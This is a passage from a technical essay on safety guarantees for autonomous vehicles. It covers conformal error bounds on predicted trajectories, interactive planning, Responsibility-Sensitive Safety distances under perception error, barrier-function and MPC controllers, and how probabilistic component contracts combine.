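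The areas are averages over all time steps and all predicted paths. At an intersection, the 95% region is as large as a square with sides of 36 m, which would cover most of the junction. Even in normal driving, going from 90% to 95% makes the region more than five times as large. (The "roundabout" scenes are ones that nuPlan labels as pick-up and drop-off areas, so that row may say little about roundabouts.)

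Lane changes fall short of the target at 90% and 95%. The shortfall is less than two percentage points and could be chance, but the method may contribute. During calibration, the score uses the closest predicted path, chosen separately at each step and in each direction. In the test, the same predicted path has to be close enough throughout. The calibration errors are therefore smaller than the errors that matter in the test.

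Shu and colleagues also estimate how long a prediction stays usable. They combine the widths of the region along and across the road into a risk value between 0 and 1, and cut the predicted path off where the value exceeds 0.8. At 80% coverage, this leaves 3.9 s of the 8 s prediction in normal driving, 1.1 s at intersections and 0.8 s for lane changes. At 95% coverage, at most half a second remains in any kind of scene. They chose the threshold themselves, so these figures are not guarantees, but I would not expect another reasonable threshold to make an 8 s prediction usable at an intersection.

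### Several likely futures

If the pedestrian may either wait or cross, a single region around one best guess wastes space, as a single ellipsoid does for tail lights that may be in either of two lanes. A contract can instead state a set of tubes, one for each manoeuvre, and guarantee that the pedestrian's path stays inside at least one of them. The planner then has to keep clear of all the tubes.

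The calculation changes little, with the score becoming the distance to the nearest predicted outcome. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests this on generated data for a vehicle at an intersection. A predictor gives one future position, its errors fall into three clusters, and the region consists of three ellipsoids around those clusters. With 2,000 calibration points and a 95% target, coverage was at least 95.4% in each of 500 runs. The region applies to a single future moment, so it is not yet a tube.

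*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) does the same for whole paths, each described by 24 numbers. On recordings of pedestrians, a set of separate regions and a single box both reached about 90% coverage, but the set had a far smaller volume, by a factor of more than a billion in two of the five scenes. In 24 dimensions, a factor of 10^9.5 means that each side of the box is only about 2.5 times as long. In one scene, a simpler method that also combines several regions did much better than the new one.

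A set of tubes still fails if none of the predicted manoeuvres is the right one. In one nuPlan scene that Shu and colleagues show, a vehicle turned left at a busy intersection, but the network predicted only lane changes to the right. A set may also leave out an unlikely manoeuvre. If 3% of pedestrians cross and 97% wait, a single tube around those who wait can have 95% coverage.

### When the planner changes what it predicts

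All of these tests used data in which the planner did not influence other road users. A planner that receives a 2 m bound around a pedestrian drives differently from one that receives none, and the pedestrian reacts to that driving. This reaction leads to new prediction errors and a new bound, which changes the driving again. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) call this a chicken-and-egg problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Exchangeability fails here even if the roads and the weather stay the same, because the car's driving shifts the distribution.

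Calibrating the bound with the planner that will go into the car is circular, because the bound is one of the planner's settings and changing it changes the planner. Engineers can get around this by choosing the bound first, say 2 m, driving with it under supervision and computing a conformal bound from the recorded errors. If the result is 2 m or less, the planner's assumption holds with the stated coverage, since the same planner produced the data. If it is more, they have to choose a larger bound and collect new drives. The guarantee applies only to the planner that passed, and every further attempt weakens the confidence, as repeated tests of a network do.

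#### Iterating until the bound settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, turn these attempts into an algorithm. The car starts with no margin. After each batch of simulated encounters, the algorithm computes a new bound, moves most of the way from the old bound to the new one, and uses the result in the next batch. It stops when the bound hardly changes.

The process provably converges if it is a contraction. Roughly, if two starting bounds differ by 1 m, the bounds computed after one round must differ by less than 1 m. Once the bound stops changing, the data come from the planner that uses it, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies. The bounds from earlier rounds have no guarantee.

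Their simulated vehicles had to cross a circle 10 m wide while avoiding one another. For comparison, one car used a bound calibrated once, on encounters in which no vehicle allowed for prediction errors. In a third version, the predictor was also retrained in every round.

| | Calibrated once | Iterated | Iterated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: predictions outside the bound (15% allowed) | 0.30% | 12.35% | 4.10% |
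| Two vehicles: goal reached without collision | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: predictions outside the bound (10% allowed) | 40.40% | 11.03% | 7.10% |
| Three vehicles: goal reached without collision | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

The single calibration erred in both directions. With two vehicles, its bound was much too wide, and the car sometimes got stuck. When three vehicles all used such bounds, movements fell outside them four times as often as allowed. An engineer can't simply add a safety factor without knowing which way the reaction will go.

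Iteration without retraining brought the miss rate close to the limit with three vehicles but did not meet the guarantee. The theory limits the share of encounters with any miss at a given prediction step, whereas the table counts single predictions. Because one miss is enough for an encounter to count against the limit, the share of such encounters was probably well above 11%. Binny and Dixit also report that the bound began to change again when they ran more rounds, so the algorithm had stopped at an unstable point. The contraction condition is meant to exclude this, but checking the condition requires knowing how the other drivers react.

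#### Limiting the change from one plan to the next

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want a guarantee in every round, including the early ones. They start with a bound so large that it is known to be safe. The car carries out its plan many times, and the recorded errors give a conformal bound q for that plan. Before the car switches to a new plan, the method adds an allowance for how far the other person's path could shift in response.

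The allowance depends on the new plan, which depends on the new bound, which includes the allowance. To break the circle, they assume that a change of 1 m in the bound can shift the other person's path by at most κ metres. The new bound r then has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ·|r − r_old|

When the bound is shrinking, the smallest solution is

r = (q + κ·r_old)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation with six quadcopters, the initial bound was 8 m, the first batch of errors gave q ≈ 1.31 m, and κ was 0.6. The formula gives (1.31 + 0.6 · 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m for the next round, so the bound moves only part of the way from 8 m towards q. After five rounds the bound was about 1.02 m, and coverage stayed above the 90% target throughout.

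The study with a car and a pedestrian shows why the allowance matters. The predictor assumed that the pedestrian would walk straight on, but the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car, more strongly the closer the car came. With the allowance, the bound settled at about 0.78 m and coverage stayed at the 90% target. Without it, coverage dropped to almost zero in the early rounds. This happened because the car's large initial bound kept it far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and the prediction errors were small. The next plan used a bound based on those small errors, so the car passed close by and the pedestrian swerved.

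By the theorem, with 95% confidence over the recorded data, each new plan is safe with at least 90% probability, provided that a plan exists that respects the bound. This guarantee holds whether or not the process has converged, which is a clear advantage over plain iteration. However, the 95% applies to each round separately, so the permitted error of 5% per round adds up to 100% over 20 rounds. A separate convergence theorem requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopters, although their bound did settle.

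My main doubt is about κ, because the proof requires other people to react smoothly, so that a small change in the car's plan changes their paths only slightly. The simulated pedestrian is built to react this way. A real pedestrian judging a gap in the traffic either goes or waits, and a small change in the car's speed can change her decision and move her by several metres. No useful κ exists for such a person. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow engineers to estimate the sensitivity from data, but an estimate from encounters in which nobody changed their mind would be far too small.

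#### Reweighting and adapting on the road

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea of an allowance to groups of vehicles and compares it with two other approaches. The first reweights old recordings to match the new planner, much as engineers can reweight frames for a foggier region. This gives coverage on average over calibration sets, and again only if engineers know the frequency ratios. The second widens the bound during operation after a miss and narrows it otherwise. This guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, so a bound that contains everything 95% of the time and nothing the other 5% would satisfy the guarantee.

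### What others may be assumed to do

Engineers can also assume a bound on how other road users move, instead of learning one, and prove that the car is safe whenever the assumption holds. The well-known Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules, for example, derive a safe distance from assumed limits on how hard others brake and accelerate. *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* (Leung, Veer et al., 2022) describes a range of possible assumptions, from a driver who keeps a constant speed or simply brakes to one who tries to cause a collision with any steering and acceleration his vehicle is capable of. Assuming the hostile driver gives the strongest proof, but Leung and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic, and a car that relied on it would drive very conservatively.

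Their own method lies in between. They use recordings of cars weaving through highway traffic without collisions to learn the range of steering and acceleration people use in each situation when a crash is possible. They then compute the worst case over this range instead of the full range that is physically possible. They report that this is less conservative than other common safety models.

Unlike a conformal bound, the learned range comes without a miss rate. It is meant to fit tightly around all the recorded behaviour, so one reckless driver in the data can widen it for everyone, and kinds of recklessness missing from the data may fall outside it. The data also contain only encounters that ended well, and the method assumes that reasonable drivers never get into a position from which they can't avoid a crash, an assumption that doesn't cover unreasonable drivers.

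#### A pedestrian steps out

Suppose a pedestrian stands 1.5 m from the path of a car approaching at 10 m/s (36 km/h). With the 0.5 s delay and 8 m/s² deceleration from the braking example, the car needs 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 m to stop. She steps out at 1.5 m/s when the car is 10 m away. She reaches its path after one second, and the car hits her at √(100 − 2 · 8 · 5) ≈ 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h.

A car can hit a pedestrian who steps into the road away from a crossing without breaking its safety contract, whether it relies on a learned tube or a fixed rule. Suppose the tube has 95% coverage, and 2% of the pedestrians in the calibration data stepped out like this when the predictor expected them to wait. The tube can leave out all of them, so the planner has no reason to slow down, and the crash is one of the permitted misses. If the car instead relies on a rule that pedestrians stay on the pavement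 except at crossings, it drives the same way, and the guarantee does not apply because the pedestrian has broken that assumption.

An assessor can see in advance from the learned contract how often such misses may happen, but not that they will be pedestrians stepping out. The rule makes that case explicit, so people can argue about whether it is a fair assumption. But the rule gives no frequency, so anyone who wants to know how safe the car is has to count how often pedestrians break it, which takes the same kind of data as a learned bound.

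Making either contract stricter restricts how the car can drive. At 99% coverage, the tube has to include at least half of the pedestrians who step out. If the predictor can't tell them from the rest, the tube has to reach into the road for everyone at the kerb, and the car slows down for all of them. A rule can't cover every movement, because at any speed the car can't stop for a pedestrian who is close enough and runs into its path within the 0.5 s delay. A contract that assumed nothing about pedestrians would therefore forbid driving past them at all.

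A better predictor would ease the conflict if it could recognise the pedestrians who are likely to step out, for example because they are looking at a phone or already leaning forward. Engineers could then calibrate a wide tube for them and a narrow one for the rest, just as they would calibrate separately for fog and clear air. They would still have to repeat the count once the cars are on the road, because people who notice that these cars always slow down may step out more often.

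## How planners and controllers use an error bound

A brake controller that uses an error bound has to make its guarantee hold for every obstacle distance the bound allows. If the estimator reports 37 m with an error of at most 2 m, the guarantee has to hold for every distance from 35 to 39 m. Without a bound, the controller assumes that the reported distance is exact. Similarly, a planner that receives a tube around a pedestrian has to choose a path that is safe wherever in the tube she walks.

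### Actions that are safe in every possible state

Let Safe(x) be the actions that are safe in state x. If the reading leaves a set X of possible states, the planner may use only the actions that are safe in all of them:

allowed actions = intersection of Safe(x) over every x in X

For a reading of 37 m, that leaves only braking. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) applies this rule to controllers written in Event-B, a formal modelling language. Designers first specify the controller as if it received the true state, then add the uncertainty. When the controller can't tell several states apart, the method keeps only the actions allowed in all of them, or computes parameters that make an action safe in each.

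Sometimes no single action is safe in every state the vehicle might be in. Suppose a lorry follows close behind, and the reading ahead could come from a stopped car or a plastic bag. Full braking is the only safe action if it is a car, but may cause a rear-end collision if it is a bag. Probabilities offer a way to choose. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labelled data to estimate how often perception mistakes one state for another, with a confidence interval for each rate. Its algorithm then computes a set of probability distributions over the true state that includes every one consistent with the readings so far. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, allows an action only if its probability of being safe meets a set threshold under all these distributions. The guarantee covers a limited number of steps and holds if the true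 error rates lie in their intervals. In four case studies, the shield made the system safer than existing methods did.

Larger sets lead to more needless braking. In the braking example, the 2 m bound raises the threshold from 35 to 37 m, but a 10 m bound would raise it to 45 m. At 20 m/s the car covers those extra 10 m in half a second, and it brakes needlessly for any obstacle that leaves the lane during that time. If the estimator also underestimates the distance by 10 m, the car brakes 55 m from the obstacle and stops 20 m before it. The braking contract allows all of this because it only requires the car not to hit the obstacle.

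### The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The same reasoning applies when the obstacle moves. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the distance that a car has to keep from the one in front:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f))

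Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during the response time, then brakes at no less than b_r. The front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last term is the front car's. For a stationary obstacle, with ρ = 0.5 s, no acceleration and b_r = 8 m/s², the formula gives the 35 m from the braking example.

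Whenever the gap is smaller than d_min, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The safety proof considers the worst case, in which the front car brakes with b_f from the start. If b_r is smaller than b_f, the gap is smallest either at the beginning or when the rear car has stopped, and the formula keeps it positive at both moments. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, presents the rules as contracts in which each car may assume that others behave responsibly and must guarantee that it does too. The condition on the gap depends only on current speeds and positions, so a program can check it at any moment.

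Hasuo quotes example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the safe distance is

6 + 0.09 + 53.05 − 25 ≈ 34.1 m

This assumes exact measurements. Now suppose the distance may be off by 2 m, the front car's speed by 1 m/s and the car's own speed by 0.2 m/s. The formula increases with v_r and decreases with v_f, so the worst case is v_r = 20.2 m/s and v_f = 19 m/s:

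6.06 + 0.09 + 54.08 − 22.56 ≈ 37.7 m

The true distance may also be 2 m shorter than the reading, so the reading has to be at least 39.7 m. Of the extra 5.5 m, 2.4 m covers possible error in the front car's speed, 2 m covers error in the distance and 1.1 m covers error in the car's own speed. If cars are 5 m long and all keep 39.7 m apart, a lane carries about 1,610 cars an hour, compared with 1,840 without the extra 5.5 m.

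Taking the worst value of every quantity is more cautious than necessary if the errors are independent, because they will rarely all reach their limits together. With independent, normally distributed errors, a margin of about 3.3 m would fail as rarely as each single bound does. Independence is doubtful for a camera, though, because a system that computes speed from successive distance estimates carries the distance errors into the speed. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit on the combined result, choosing a safety distance so that the probability of it being too short stays below a risk threshold.

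The example values also leave some braking capacity in reserve. Hasuo's 4 m/s² is comfortable braking, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² would need a gap of only 7.6 m. An error larger than its bound therefore need not cause a crash. The safety proof does not include this reserve, because it assumes braking of only 4 m/s².

### Every world consistent with perception

Intervals cover errors in distance and speed, but perception can also misclassify objects. *PURSS* (2020), by Rick Salay, Krzysztof Czarnecki and colleagues, extends RSS to both kinds of error (the name stands for perceptual-uncertainty-aware RSS). According to Czarnecki, in *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, perception reports an imprecise world model, which represents a set of precise descriptions of the surroundings instead of just one. Each number becomes an interval, and any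 class in doubt becomes a broader one, so a "front vehicle" may become a "lane obstruction". An action counts as safe only if it is safe under every description in the set.

In this scheme, a perception error is dangerous only if it makes an unsafe action look safe, so many errors do not matter. For example, mistaking a pedestrian walking at 0.1 m/s for one standing still is harmless if the same actions are safe in both cases.

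The set of possible worlds depends on how often it is allowed to miss the true one. At a permitted miss rate of 10⁻⁴, perception may be able to establish that the object ahead is a moving vehicle, but at 10⁻⁹ it may establish only that something is blocking the lane. For decisions at the stricter rate, the car has to treat the object as stationary. With Hasuo's values, that assumption raises the safe distance from 34.1 to 59.1 m, so uncertainty about the object's class can add far more distance than uncertainty about the measurements.

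Czarnecki gives example requirements that follow from this approach. Perception has to recognise whether something obstructs the lane and measure its distance to within 5 cm, with a miss rate of 10⁻⁹, during all driving time in the design domain. To tell a moving vehicle from a stationary obstacle, it needs an accuracy of 25 cm and 0.5 m/s with a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, only 90% of the time. If these rates apply to single frames, supporting the stricter one with 95% confidence would take about three billion independent frames without a miss. Czarnecki concedes in these 2019 slides that nobody could then assure machine learning to the level collision avoidance requires, and he sees its use in reducing risk further ahead of time. He also says that RSS makes cars drive more conservatively than humans do, for example when negotiating a merge.

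The set of possible worlds still leaves out objects that perception misses. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, distinguish uncertainty about an object's state, its class and its existence. Intervals can represent uncertainty about state, and broader classes can represent uncertainty about class, but an overlooked pedestrian is missing from every world in the set. To account for such a pedestrian, perception would also have to report the areas where it can't rule out an object.

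### Friction, slope and braking

The formula also needs values that no camera measures directly. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, object that both braking rates depend on conditions that can change during the manoeuvre. On a downhill slope with angle θ and friction coefficient μ, a car can decelerate by at most

g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On ice with μ = 0.1, a downhill slope of 10% reduces this to zero, so the car can't slow down at all. Bends have a similar effect, because steering uses up some of the tyres' grip. At 20 m/s on a bend with a radius of 100 m, tyres that can provide 8 m/s² in total have only √(8² − 4²) ≈ 6.9 m/s² left for braking at first.

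The front car's braking is just as uncertain. Its owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes, and in snow it may brake on a cleared track while the car behind slides on ice a little to one side. Koopman and colleagues computed the safe distance for a range of braking rates, with both cars at 25 m/s, a response time of 0.5 s and an acceleration of up to 0.3 g during that time. Part of their result, which uses the worst combination of values in each cell, is as follows:

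| Front car brakes with | Rear car brakes with 0.05–0.1 g | Rear car brakes with 0.3–0.4 g | Rear car brakes with 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 g | 621 m | 26 m | 2 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695 m | 100 m | 41 m |
| over 1 g | 727 m | 132 m | 72 m |

The last row gives the figures for a front car that stops instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already pointed out that traffic could not flow normally under this assumption, and they want regulators to set reasonable values. A regulator can set what one driver may assume about another's brakes, but can't set the friction of the road. As long as uncertainty about grip can add hundreds of metres, a perception bound of 2 m matters little.

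Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the formula does not cover. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the rear car responds after 0.5 s without accelerating and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car stops in a shorter distance. Yet the gap between the cars shrinks by 0.5 m during the response time and by another 0.5 m before the rear car slows to the front car's speed. If the rear car started less than 1 m behind, it would hit the front car before either stopped. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear car. Koopman and colleagues add a formula for it.

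Koopman and colleagues handle the uncertainty by dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph. Engineers prove the safe distance for the worst values within each, and a separate part of the system selects the domain that applies. This part can use indirect evidence, for example by switching to an ice setting before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The approach keeps the proofs free of probabilities, but the car is safe only if the selection is right. Koopman and colleagues admit that this may look like moving the uncertainty elsewhere, and they leave the mathematics of the selection to future work.

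### A barrier function with a conformal error bound

RSS prescribes a distance and a response. A control barrier function instead limits every command, including those in ordinary driving. It is a function h of the state that is positive where the car is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. For the braking car, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The controller may use only commands for which

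rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

with a constant γ > 0. The value of h may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero, so it never becomes negative.

Yang and colleagues combined such a function with their conformal bound for a simulated one-tenth-scale car, which has to drive along a corridor 1.5 m wide and turn a corner. Let p be the car's distance from the left wall and u its sideways velocity to the right. The two walls then require

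u ≥ −γ·p and u ≤ γ·(1.5 − p)

The controller has only an estimate p̂, which may be off by up to Δ. It therefore has to satisfy both conditions for the worst value of p:

u ≥ −γ·(p̂ − Δ) and u ≤ γ·(1.5 − p̂ − Δ)

In effect, each wall moves inwards by Δ. With the chosen Δ of 0.35 m, the car has 0.8 m of corridor left. If Δ were larger than 0.75 m, no command would satisfy both conditions.

At each update, an ordinary controller proposes a command, and an optimiser replaces it with the nearest one that meets the conditions. The car keeps this command until it could have moved far enough for the error in the old estimate to exceed Δ. The conformal bound was 0.34 m, which leaves a centimetre of movement, and the car covers that in less than 10 ms at full speed. A larger Δ would allow more time between updates but make the corridor narrower.

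With the margin, the car stayed clear of the walls in 93 of 100 simulated 30 s runs, compared with only 16 when it used the same estimates without a margin. The bound had a target coverage of 75%, so most safe runs probably included some estimates with errors larger than the bound. Such an error does harm only if the car is near a wall and the error is in the wrong direction. Yang and colleagues did not test a margin chosen by hand, so the experiment shows the value of having a margin more than the value of calibrating it. They also used samples to estimate some of the constants that the proof requires.

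The proven guarantee is much weaker than the result. It gives a 75% chance of safety until the next update. If misses are independent, the chance over m updates is 0.75ᵐ, which falls below 6% after ten updates, and a 30 s run has thousands of updates. To guarantee 99% over 4,000 updates, the miss rate would have to be about 2.5 in a million, which would require about 400,000 calibration readings at every grid point.

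### Cruise control with a tube of possible distances

The barrier function looks only at the present rate of change. Model predictive control plans a few seconds ahead, applies the start of the plan and then computes a new one. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2025), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, use it to keep a safe distance from the car in front, in five steps:

1. Three different networks estimate the distance from the pictures of two cameras. Each also outputs a variance. The combined estimate μ is their average, and the combined standard deviation σ grows when they disagree.
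2. A conformal calibration on 10,000 examples turns σ into an interval, μ ± qσ, which misses the true distance with a probability of at most α.
3. The difference between two successive distances gives the relative speed. Both intervals have to hold for this, so the guaranteed coverage falls to 1 − 2α.
4. The controller carries the intervals forward for 3 s. The result is a tube of possible distances around the predicted one.
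5. An optimiser looks for accelerations that keep the whole tube at least 10 m from the car in front. It also weighs comfort, effort and the driver's chosen speed.

The speed estimate in step 3 is the weak point. If each distance has an error of up to 1 m, the relative speed may be off by up to 2 m/s when the pictures are 1 s apart, and by up to 20 m/s when they are 0.1 s apart, which makes the estimate useless. This error also widens the tube. With pictures 1 s apart, its half-width grows from 1 m to 3, 5 and 7 m after 1, 2 and 3 s.

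Li and colleagues assume that the car in front keeps a constant speed between pictures, and a longer gap between pictures improves the speed estimate only if this is true. The tube extends the assumption over the full 3 s. If the car in front brakes from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m instead of covering 60 m, so it ends up 35 m nearer than predicted. Computing a new plan every 0.1 s helps the following car react, but the guarantee doesn't cover braking by the car in front. RSS, by contrast, allows for hard braking by the car in front but assumes that perception is exact.

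With a fixed α, the tube may be so wide that no acceleration is suitable. The optimiser therefore also chooses q, with a reward for larger values. The calibration data then give the miss rate α̂ for that q, and the controller reports a safety probability of at least 1 − 2α̂. If even the estimate without any interval violates the limits, the car brakes fully.

Letting the optimiser choose the miss rate q is useful when the car has no fully safe option, but the reported probability is not a strict guarantee. Conformal prediction requires q to be chosen before the new picture arrives, whereas here the optimiser chooses it based on that picture. If q tends to be small when the error is large, the true probability is lower than the reported one.

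The evidence is also thinner than for the corridor. Li and colleagues trained the networks in CARLA with one model of car in front, in clear weather at noon. The intervals widened, as they should, in rain, at night and when the images contained disturbances designed to mislead the networks, but without calibration data from those conditions nothing guarantees that they widened enough. At 20 m, the car in front appeared as no more than a dark pixel, yet a car travelling at the permitted 20 m/s needs over 33 m to stop with the permitted braking of 6 m/s². The paper describes one driving test in detail, in which the car starts too close, brakes hard and then follows the other at a safe distance. It reports no collision count over many runs and no comparison with another controller.

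### When an uncertainty estimate improves driving

Neither experiment shows how good an uncertainty estimate has to be. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that an estimate is meaningful only in relation to how the rest of the system uses it. The paper starts from a contract for the whole system, which limits the probability that a cost, such as that of a collision, exceeds a threshold. It then measures how the planner and controller behave and derives what the perception or prediction component must still guarantee. This remaining guarantee is called a quotient in contract theory.

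Suppose the distance estimator makes a dangerous error in 2% of approaches, each of which ends in a collision unless the planner brakes early. The system contract allows collisions in at most 0.5% of approaches. If the planner brakes early whenever the reported uncertainty is high, and this always prevents the collision, the uncertainty has to be high in at least 75% of the dangerous approaches. If early braking prevents only half of the collisions, at least 1% of approaches end in one, and the system violates the contract even with a perfect uncertainty estimate. The engineers would then have to improve the planner or the distance estimates.

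Their other analysis measures robustness. It shifts the system's input by various amounts and collects all the shifts for which the average cost stays acceptable. A larger set means a more robust system. The braking car shows why a fixed margin may not help. In this example, a stop is acceptable if the car ends up between 0 and 20 m short of the obstacle. With a braking threshold of 35 m, the car tolerates readings that are between 20 m too short and exact. Raising the threshold to 45 m moves this range to between 10 m too short and 10 m too long, but it is still 20 m wide. If the estimator instead correctly reports the size of its error, though not its direction, the car can add that amount to the 35 m threshold. It then tolerates readings up to 10 m too short and, as long as it sees the obstacle early enough, any reading that is too long.

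Deglurkar and colleagues applied both analyses to an aircraft system that detects runway incursions and to a driving system, using recorded drives from Boston and Singapore for the latter. In the driving system, a network predicts the movements of other road users. One measure of its uncertainty is how widely the predicted positions scatter within the most likely manoeuvre, and another is how evenly the probability is divided among manoeuvres. If a pedestrian is about equally likely to wait or cross, the scatter can still be small, so a planner that uses only the scatter would get no indication that it should slow down. Deglurkar and colleagues report that the analyses can compare such measures and reveal trade-offs between designs.

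### Networks that output only a command

All these methods need a distance or predicted position to attach a bound to. An end-to-end network maps sensor data directly to steering, throttle and brake commands, and may not output any intermediate distance. A contract can then apply only to the final command. In the braking example, the contract would require full braking whenever the true distance is 35 m or less.

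*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that checks each command just before it reaches the vehicle, using five rules that cover obstacles, speed, red lights, pedestrians and steering in fast bends. If a command breaks a rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies all five. The obstacle rule uses a stopping distance much like that of RSS. It applies only to objects near the network's planned path, so parked cars at the kerb don't trigger the brakes.

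In tests with TransFuser v6, an existing driving network, the guard raised the success rate by 15% and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53%, with no retraining and no loss in the overall driving score.

To apply the rules, however, the guard needs the positions of obstacles. It takes detected objects, a map of the surroundings and the planned path from the driving network itself, and adds radar measurements. An error in the network can therefore make both the command and the check wrong. The radar offers some protection, because it can detect a solid object that the network did not recognise, and the guard always uses the stricter of the two limits.

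The stopping-distance formula has no term for errors in the measured distance or speeds. For red lights, the guard does take uncertainty into account, but in the opposite way to PURSS. When the network recognises a red light with low confidence, the guard applies a milder restriction instead of requiring a full stop. Under PURSS, a light that might be red would have to count as red. The milder rule avoids abrupt stops for lights that aren't there, but sometimes makes the car brake too gently for a real red light.

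Engineers can test the contract on the final command without such estimates. They drive with instruments that measure the true distance, count how often the network fails to brake at 35 m or less, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. To enforce the contract in a car without those instruments, the guard needs its own distance estimate and an error bound for it.

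## Combining probabilistic contracts of several components

The proof that the braking car stops in time combines three contracts: the estimator's error stays within 2 m, the controller brakes fully at any reading of 37 m or less, and the brakes deliver 8 m/s². If all three always hold, the car always stops in time. If the estimator's and the brakes' contracts each hold only 99% of the time, engineers need a rule for deriving a guarantee for the whole car, and the choice of rule depends on what "99% of the time" refers to.

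### Where the probability goes

Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017), in *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, put the probability inside the formula. Their language, stochastic signal temporal logic, builds on statements that a condition holds at one moment with a probability of at least p. Words such as "always" and "until" stand outside these statements. For the distance estimator, a guarantee in this language could be

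at every moment of the approach: P(error ≤ 2 m) ≥ 0.99

Hampus and Nyberg (2024), in *Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications*, instead attach the probability to a whole run, such as a complete approach:

P(error ≤ 2 m at every moment of the approach) ≥ 0.99

The meaning of a guarantee depends on the order of "at every moment" and "with a probability of 99%". Suppose two cameras each observe an obstacle for 50 frames per approach. One is loose in its mounting, and in one approach out of 100 all its readings are 15 m too long. The other is noisy, and each frame has an independent 1% chance of a reading that is 15 m too long. Both cameras are accurate with a probability of 99% at any given moment, so both meet the guarantee for single moments. However, the loose camera is accurate throughout 99% of approaches, and the noisy one throughout only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

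A guarantee that something always holds is therefore stricter when the probability covers whole runs, while a guarantee that something happens at least once is stricter when the probability applies to a single moment. Suppose a detector has a 40% probability of finding a pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames. The probability that it finds her at least once in ten frames is 1 − 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 99.4%. The detector meets a 99% guarantee over runs but not one for single moments, because its probability of finding her is only 40% in any given frame.

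Li and colleagues apply probabilities to single moments because some controllers need them in that form. A controller that plans by optimisation has to limit the probability of a bad value at each future time step, and standard solvers can handle such limits. A contract's assumption can also include a probability. For example, a brake controller's contract may assume that the distance error has a 99% probability of being within 2 m at each moment.

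Confidence should be stated outside both kinds of formula. ScenicProver, the tool by Vin and colleagues, checks whether each simulated run satisfies the contract. The contract's reliability is the probability that a run satisfies it. A test gives a lower bound on this reliability, and the confidence applies to that bound, not to the runs.

### Random surroundings and random components

Theories of probabilistic contracts also differ in where the randomness comes from. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) places it in the inputs, and the contract lists the random inputs with their probability distribution. A manufacturer can therefore tell a supplier how often it rains and ask for a part that keeps its guarantee in 90% of runs. All other inputs may take any value, and the part must meet this requirement even for the worst of those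 values.

If two components satisfy their contracts with probabilities β₁ and β₂, the theory gives a probability of β₁·β₂ for the combination. Multiplying is correct because, by definition, the two contracts share no random input and their inputs are treated as independent. A camera and a laser scanner in the same fog share the fog as a random input, so the theory can't combine their contracts without changing them. Engineers could declare the fog non-random in one contract, but that sensor would then have to meet its guarantee even in the worst fog.

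In *Probabilistic contracts for component-based design*, Gössler, Xu and Girault place the randomness in the component, which they model as moving between states with given probabilities. Hampus and Nyberg require no particular model and allow any probability distribution over runs. Their later work, *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, lists machine learning, hardware failures, ghost objects reported by sensors and human behaviour among the sources of randomness. It illustrates its proof rules with an emergency brake. Vin and colleagues regard such work, including *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2025), as mainly abstract theory that leaves open how to verify the individual contracts.

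### Adding up the failures

Suppose the estimator keeps its guarantee in a share p₁ of runs and the brakes keep theirs in a share p₂. The controller always works. The car can then fail only in runs in which the estimator or the brakes fail, and the probability of such a run is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. The car therefore stops in time with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − 1

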